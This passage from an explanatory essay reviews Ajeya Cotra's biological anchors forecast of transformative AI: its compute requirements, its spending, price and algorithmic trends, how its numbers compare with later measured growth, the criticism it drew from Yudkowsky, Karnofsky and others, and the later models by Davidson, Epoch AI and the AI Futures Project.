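| None of these | more than all of them | 10% |

The weights are judgements, and no calculation lies behind them. Around each median is a distribution several orders of magnitude wide, and Cotra added the distributions up in proportion to their weights:

**chance by a given year = sum of (weight × share of that anchor's distribution that is affordable)**

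For example, suppose the short-horizon anchor has a weight of 20 percent, and the compute a developer can afford in some year covers 80 percent of that anchor's distribution. The anchor then adds 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 percentage points, to the total probability for that year.

### What a developer can afford

The amount of compute a developer can afford is the money it will spend on one training run multiplied by the FLOP a dollar buys. Cotra expected the most expensive run to cost $1 billion in 2025. After that, she expected spending to double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy, a limit she based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project.

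She expected a dollar to buy 4e17 FLOP in 2025 and the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years, levelling off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. Prices had recently been falling more slowly, but the faster trend before 2008 had lasted much longer, and she also expected a one-time sixfold gain from chips designed for AI.

Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given model needs. Cotra's main evidence was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, who retrained the best image classifiers of 2012 to 2019. The 2019 classifier needed 44 times less compute to match the 2012 one, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra chose slower rates for a transformative model, with halvings every 2 to 3.5 years. She reasoned that researchers can test improvements directly on an image benchmark but not on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. She also capped the total gain for each anchor,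 with lower caps where the compute requirement was already low.

A simplified version of her calculation shows how these projections interact. In it, each trend continues at a constant rate until it reaches its ceiling, and US GDP starts at $21 trillion in 2020 and grows 3 percent a year.

| Anchor | Requirement halves every | Largest possible reduction | Median becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|---|
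| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100 times | 2028 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100 times | 2035 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000 times | 2042 |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000 times | 2044 |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10,000 times | 2063 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000 times | 2078 |

In the medium-horizon row, algorithmic progress has reached its ceiling by 2044, which cuts the requirement from 3e34 to 3e31 FLOP. Spending has also reached its ceiling, about $430 billion. At about 8e19 FLOP per dollar, that buys 3.3e31 FLOP, just enough to meet the requirement.

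Cotra's full calculation gives about an 8 percent chance that the compute is affordable by 2030, 46 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. According to Epoch AI, the chance reaches 50 percent in 2052, and Cotra rounded this to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model's probabilities were too high for the early years, because obstacles such as regulation could intervene, and too low for the late ones, because researchers would have found other routes by then.

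### The affordability forecasts so far

Cotra's inputs for 2025 are $1 billion of spending and 4e17 FLOP per dollar, which multiply to 4e26 FLOP. Grok 4, the largest known training run from that year, used about 5e26 FLOP, so the forecast of physical compute she made five years earlier was close.

Two offsetting errors helped the original forecast. By 2022 Cotra had raised her estimate of how much compute a dollar would buy in 2025 to 3.8e18 FLOP, nearly ten times the original figure, and she doubted that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by then. At the revised price, 5e26 FLOP would cost only about $130 million.

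In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks whose participants included 80 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model without changing her anchors.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Most expensive run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
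| Spending doubles every | 2 to 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of compute halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Requirement halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance by 2050 | 46% | 20% |
| Median date | about 2050 | about 2090 |

The two forecasts therefore differ by forty years, even though they use the same anchors. Different assumptions about spending growth contributed most to the gap. The superforecasters' inputs imply that the largest training run in 2024 would use about 2.5e25 FLOP, and Grok 4 used 20 times that a year later. Their questions did not match Cotra's inputs exactly, since they forecast retail chip prices and large companies pay only a third to a half of those. But by 2023 developers had already spent more on a single run than the superforecasters expected for 2024.

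With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2070, but in a survey after the tournament the superforecasters themselves put the chance at under 4 percent.

Epoch AI's own projection of the largest training run leaves out algorithmic progress. Its median for 2025 was 8e25 FLOP, about a sixth of what Grok 4 used, and Grok 4 is also above the top of the 95 percent interval. The projection agrees with the simplified version of Cotra's calculation about the next few years, but for 2050 it gives 2e35 FLOP, almost a thousand times as much.

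### How far an error moves the date

If effective compute grows by a constant factor each year, then:

**years of delay = orders of magnitude added ÷ log₁₀(yearly growth factor)**

Raising the horizon length H from 32 seconds to one year adds six orders of magnitude to the compute needed. If available compute grows 3.6-fold per year, this delays the date by 6 ÷ 0.556, or about 11 years. An error of one order of magnitude in the brain's FLOP/s changes the total compute needed by 1.8 orders of magnitude, because the FLOP/s estimate also affects the number of parameters.

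| Change | Orders of magnitude added | Delay at 2.6-fold growth | At 3.6-fold | At 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H from 32 seconds to 1 year | 6 | 14 years | 11 years | 6 years |
| H from 32 seconds to 8.8 hours | 3 | 7 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| Brain FLOP/s ten times higher | 1.8 | 4 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |
| Brain FLOP/s at 1e17 instead of 1e15 | 3.6 | 9 years | 6 years | 3.5 years |

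The first growth rate follows from Cotra's settings for the years after 2025, using the medium-horizon rate of algorithmic progress. The other two come from a later retrospective.

An error in the growth rate instead scales the entire wait. Training GPT-3 took about 3e23 FLOP, so in 2020 the medium-horizon estimate was 11 orders of magnitude higher. Closing that gap takes 26 years if compute grows 2.6-fold a year, 20 years at 3.6-fold and 11 years at 10.7-fold, giving arrival dates of 2046, 2040 and 2031. Going from the slowest rate to the fastest moves the date by 15 years, about as much as a millionfold error in H does at the slowest rate.

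All this assumes constant growth, but in Cotra's model growth slows. Her short, medium and long estimates are about three and a half orders of magnitude apart. In the simplified calculation, going from short to medium takes nine years and going from medium to long takes 19, because by the mid-2040s spending can grow only as fast as GDP and algorithms have little room left to improve. The same error in H therefore moves the date much further if it pushes the requirement past the point where growth slows.

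Growth in training compute may slow soon. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that training compute has been growing 3.55-fold a year, mostly because developers keep spending more. A $140 billion system in 2028 could train a model with about 5e28 FLOP. Once spending stops rising, compute grows only because prices fall, at 1.4-fold a year. At that rate it would take until 2050 to repeat the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028. Gaining six orders of magnitude of effective compute would then take about ten years if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, or 23 years if their improvement slowed to 1.3-fold.

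Epoch AI judged that training runs of 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030 if developers were willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year from 2020 to 2030, such a run would be equivalent to 1.2e34 FLOP with 2020 methods, which is within a factor of three of Cotra's medium-horizon median.

### The scorecard

John Crox compared the growth that forecasters had assumed with the growth Epoch AI later measured, and Scott Alexander used the comparison in his February 2026 review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Alexander's version groups Cotra's assumptions with those of Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023.

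| Yearly growth factor | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute | 3.6 | 10.7 |

(The number 3.6 appears twice by coincidence. The 2.8 comes from dividing 3.6 by 1.3.)

Alexander concluded that the anchors caused little of the forecast's error and that the estimate of algorithmic progress caused most of it. On these figures, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. He attributes the error to the choice of evidence. Matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy task by 2019, with most of the simple improvements already made, and later research found that measured progress can vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Cotra's decision to slow the rate further mattered less, because Hernandez and Brown's unadjusted figure is equivalent to 1.7-fold a year, already far below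 3-fold.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She was almost as doubtful about her hardware prices, and Hadshar quotes her calling them the estimates "most likely to be knowably mistaken". *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, from 2022, had already pointed out that she put most of her effort into the compute requirement, which spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and relatively little into the three growth trends.

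Crox's original post supports part of Alexander's diagnosis but gives different numbers. It puts the growth of effective compute in Davidson's model at about 2.5-fold a year, rather than 3.6, and the measured growth at about 12-fold. Cotra's settings imply growth of 2.6-fold a year after 2025, close to Crox's figure for Davidson. If her figure is the baseline, algorithms explain only a little over half of the shortfall, and physical compute growing faster than she expected explains the rest.

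The figures still agree reasonably well with Epoch AI's current ones. Epoch estimates that training compute for leading language models grows fivefold a year. Multiplying that by threefold yearly gains from algorithms gives 15-fold growth. Using Epoch's figure of 3.3-fold yearly growth in the capacity of the largest data centre instead gives about 10-fold. However, growth beyond Grok 4's training run is an extrapolation.

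### Where the 2030 date comes from

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 once Crox enters Epoch AI's growth figures. Crox's post shows that it took more than that:

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

Crox then added a gradual slowdown and ran three scenarios, which ended in 2026, 2027–28 and 2035. The date of 2030 is their average.

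The second change cut the compute needed for full automation from 1e36 to 2e32 effective FLOP, a factor of 5,000. Crox based the new figure on the AI systems of 2024 rather than on the brain. He guessed that these systems could do 2.5 percent of the work in AI research, estimated their training at 1e27 effective FLOP, and used Davidson's assumption that going from 1 percent to 100 percent takes six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP. He admitted that the 2.5 percent was hard to support with data. He attributed only about half of the shift to faster growth, so the re-run does not show that the anchors were right and only the growth rates were wrong.

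Cotra's medium-horizon estimate can give a date of 2030 without a lower compute requirement. Starting from Grok 4's 1.2e29 FLOP (in 2020 terms) in July 2025, growth of 10.7-fold a year would reach the required 3e34 FLOP in a little over five years, in late 2030. But this means dropping her ceiling on algorithmic progress. At threefold a year, algorithmic progress would have reached her 1,000-fold limit for the medium-horizon requirement in 2026. With the limit in place, only growth in physical compute can close the remaining gap, and the date moves to 2034.

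The anchors affect the date less than one might expect because the high and low ones partly cancel. Alexander notes that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor would barely change the forecast. In the simplified calculation, it would move the median from about 2052 to 2044, a much smaller shift than changes in the growth rates can produce.

A formal test of each input might have exposed the problem. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, objected in an earlier review that Cotra had used single values for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices instead of distributions that change over time. He thought this made the model overconfident. The model assigned less than a 10 percent chance to dates that many forecasters now consider the most likely.

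### Does the brain tell a forecaster anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole approach in 2021. *Bio Anchors*, which reproduces parts of Alexander's 2022 account of the dispute, presents his case as an imagined conversation. In it, Open Philanthropy says that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have given a date around 2050. Yudkowsky replies that people keep making such estimates, and that someone will publish another one showing AI 30 years away when it is two years away.

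His main reason was that brains and computers use their operations so differently that knowing the total for one is little help in estimating the total for the other. He also expected the decisive advance to be a new kind of method, which trends in the efficiency of existing methods would not capture. An engineer in 1900 without a working aeroplane design could not have made up for that by using more of the materials available.

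In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky argued that most of this criticism was aimed at assumptions the report does not make. Cotra estimated when developers could afford to build transformative AI by training one enormous model with 2020 methods. She did not claim that they would build it that way, and she treated the estimate as one input to a broader judgement.

Five years of evidence have not completely favoured either side. No new paradigm has replaced deep learning, and Alexander counts only one break in the trends since Cotra's report, the faster growth of METR time horizons since 2024. But Yudkowsky had also argued that 2050 was too late, because either deep learning would work soon or researchers would find something better in the thirty years that Cotra's forecast allowed. The first possibility now looks more likely, and his conclusion about the date was better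 than hers.

A later exchange concerned how much the anchors constrain a forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet when it came out, changing each input to what he believed, and getting a median of about 2030. A critic replied that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, the date must come from the forecaster's intuition. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already think.

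The critic has a point about the brain figure. Carlsmith's central range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s leads to a range of more than seven orders of magnitude in the training total, and H can add as many as nine more. With ranges that wide, one can defend almost any date this century. Kokotajlo's defence is stronger for the structure of the model, because he had to state separate values for spending, prices and algorithms, and other people could check each one against data.

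### Does the result rest on hardware?

According to nostalgebraist, Cotra's model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue. If compute keeps getting cheaper for decades, people will eventually be able to afford the amount estimated by any of the model's anchors, even the one based on rerunning evolution.

This is largely correct for Cotra's original numbers. If the price of compute stayed at its 2025 level in the simplified calculation, a developer spending 1 percent of US GDP in 2050 could buy 2e29 FLOP, about 1/150 of the medium-horizon median. Only the lifetime and short-horizon medians would become affordable this century.

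With the measured growth rates, hardware matters much less. Threefold yearly gains from algorithms alone would bring a run the size of Grok 4's to the medium-horizon median in about 11 years, by late 2036. A real freeze in compute prices would slow this down, because researchers also need compute to discover better algorithms. Alexander treats continued hardware progress as one background assumption among many. He thinks nostalgebraist made a more useful point in passing, that the algorithm forecast rested on a single paper about image classifiers.

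### Bounds instead of a date

Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms but still relied on the report. His *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* contrasts Cotra's model with a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature. Cotra's model leaves out influences that are certain to matter, such as how hard it is to find suitable training data and set up realistic tasks. Developers also probably won't train one model on long tasks by blind trial and error. Karnofsky expected narrow systems to spread through the economy and gradually take on broader work, until some combination of them could automate research.

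What the model could do, he argued, was show which probabilities were hard to defend:

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10 to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25 to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33 to 90% |

The case for the later dates is that by 2060 a developer could afford nearly any training run required under the anchors, and researchers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. A forecaster who gave human-level AI less than a 25 percent chance by then would have to explain what was still missing.

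This is a good argument for the lower bounds but a weaker one for the upper bounds. Affordable compute makes success more likely, so it supports a minimum probability. A maximum requires confidence that developers cannot succeed with much less compute, which the anchors cannot justify. The first upper bound has lost support, as several forecasters now put the chance of comparable systems by 2036 above 50 percent, including Cotra for a somewhat weaker milestone.

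### What later models keep

Davidson's model, published by Open Philanthropy, keeps Cotra's method of estimating the training requirement and adds a feedback loop. Cotra assumed that trends in algorithms and prices would continue regardless of what AI can do. In Davidson's model, AI systems take over part of the research that drives those trends.

His central quantity is the gap in effective compute between an AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and one that could do all of them. His best guess is four orders of magnitude, so if full automation takes 1e36 effective FLOP, AI would reach the 20 percent level at 1e32. After that, each increase in automation speeds up research on software and chips, so the next increase comes sooner.

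The feedback changes how far an error in the compute requirement shifts the date. In Crox's re-run, the effective compute of the largest models grows by about ten orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation. At that pace, covering the six orders of magnitude between a 32-second horizon and a one-year horizon would take a little over a year. Growth is that fast only if AI systems are already doing most of the research by then, and a longer horizon could delay that too.

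Davidson's settings gave a date of about 2040 (Alexander gives 2043). GATE, Epoch AI's later model of how AI automation would affect the economy, also takes its training requirement from the anchors and has a similar feedback loop. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that GATE's median settings give 2034.

The AI Futures Project kept effective compute and the feedback from automated research but stopped basing the compute requirement on the brain, because its forecasters think the performance of existing AI systems is now better evidence. Their December 2025 model extends the trend in METR time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an "automated coder" would need. They define this as an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

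This replaces one hard judgement with another. Cotra had to choose H, and the AI Futures forecasters have to choose the METR time horizon at which an AI could replace a company's programmers. They also have to decide how much easier each successive doubling of the horizon becomes, since an AI that outperformed people at every task length would have an infinite horizon.

After the automated coder arrives, progress in the model depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. The pace is set by whether this skill improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Outcomes range from superintelligence within months to a stall that ends only with more hardware.

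The December version predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the median was late 2030. His personal estimate was mid-2032, with an 80 percent range from 2027 to 2085, because he allowed for mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. That is a wide range for a model its makers consider the best available, and it ends after the date when, in Cotra's model, even evolution's computation becomes affordable.

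The project also checks its results against AI companies' revenue, which is about $20 billion and growing 4.1-fold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The forecasters give this some weight but note that such trends often change.

Their mid-2026 revision added more evidence of this kind, from revenue and from "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up people's work. Both draw on real work, unlike METR's self-contained tasks. The new evidence moved the forecast dates only slightly earlier, and the forecasters said they were somewhat more confident in them.

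### Cotra's own revisions

Cotra gave new probabilities in *two year update on my personal ai timelines*.

| Transformative AI by | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 15% |
| 2036 | 35% |
| 2040 | about 50% |
| 2050 | 60% |

Her median moved ten years earlier, partly because she now thought automating AI research would be enough and partly because AI had progressed faster than she expected. As reasons for a later date, she listed possible regulation and the size of the investments developers would need.

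She has since shortened her forecast further, giving estimates in an online discussion that imply about a 25 percent chance by 2028 and 50 percent by 2031 or 2032. One reader calculated that her 2020 model had assigned about 5 percent and 9 to 11 percent to the same dates, so the probabilities had risen roughly fivefold. The comparison exaggerates the change, because the newer estimates are for a less demanding milestone than transformative AI. The 2020 model also estimated when a developer could first afford the training run, and the developer would still have to build the model.
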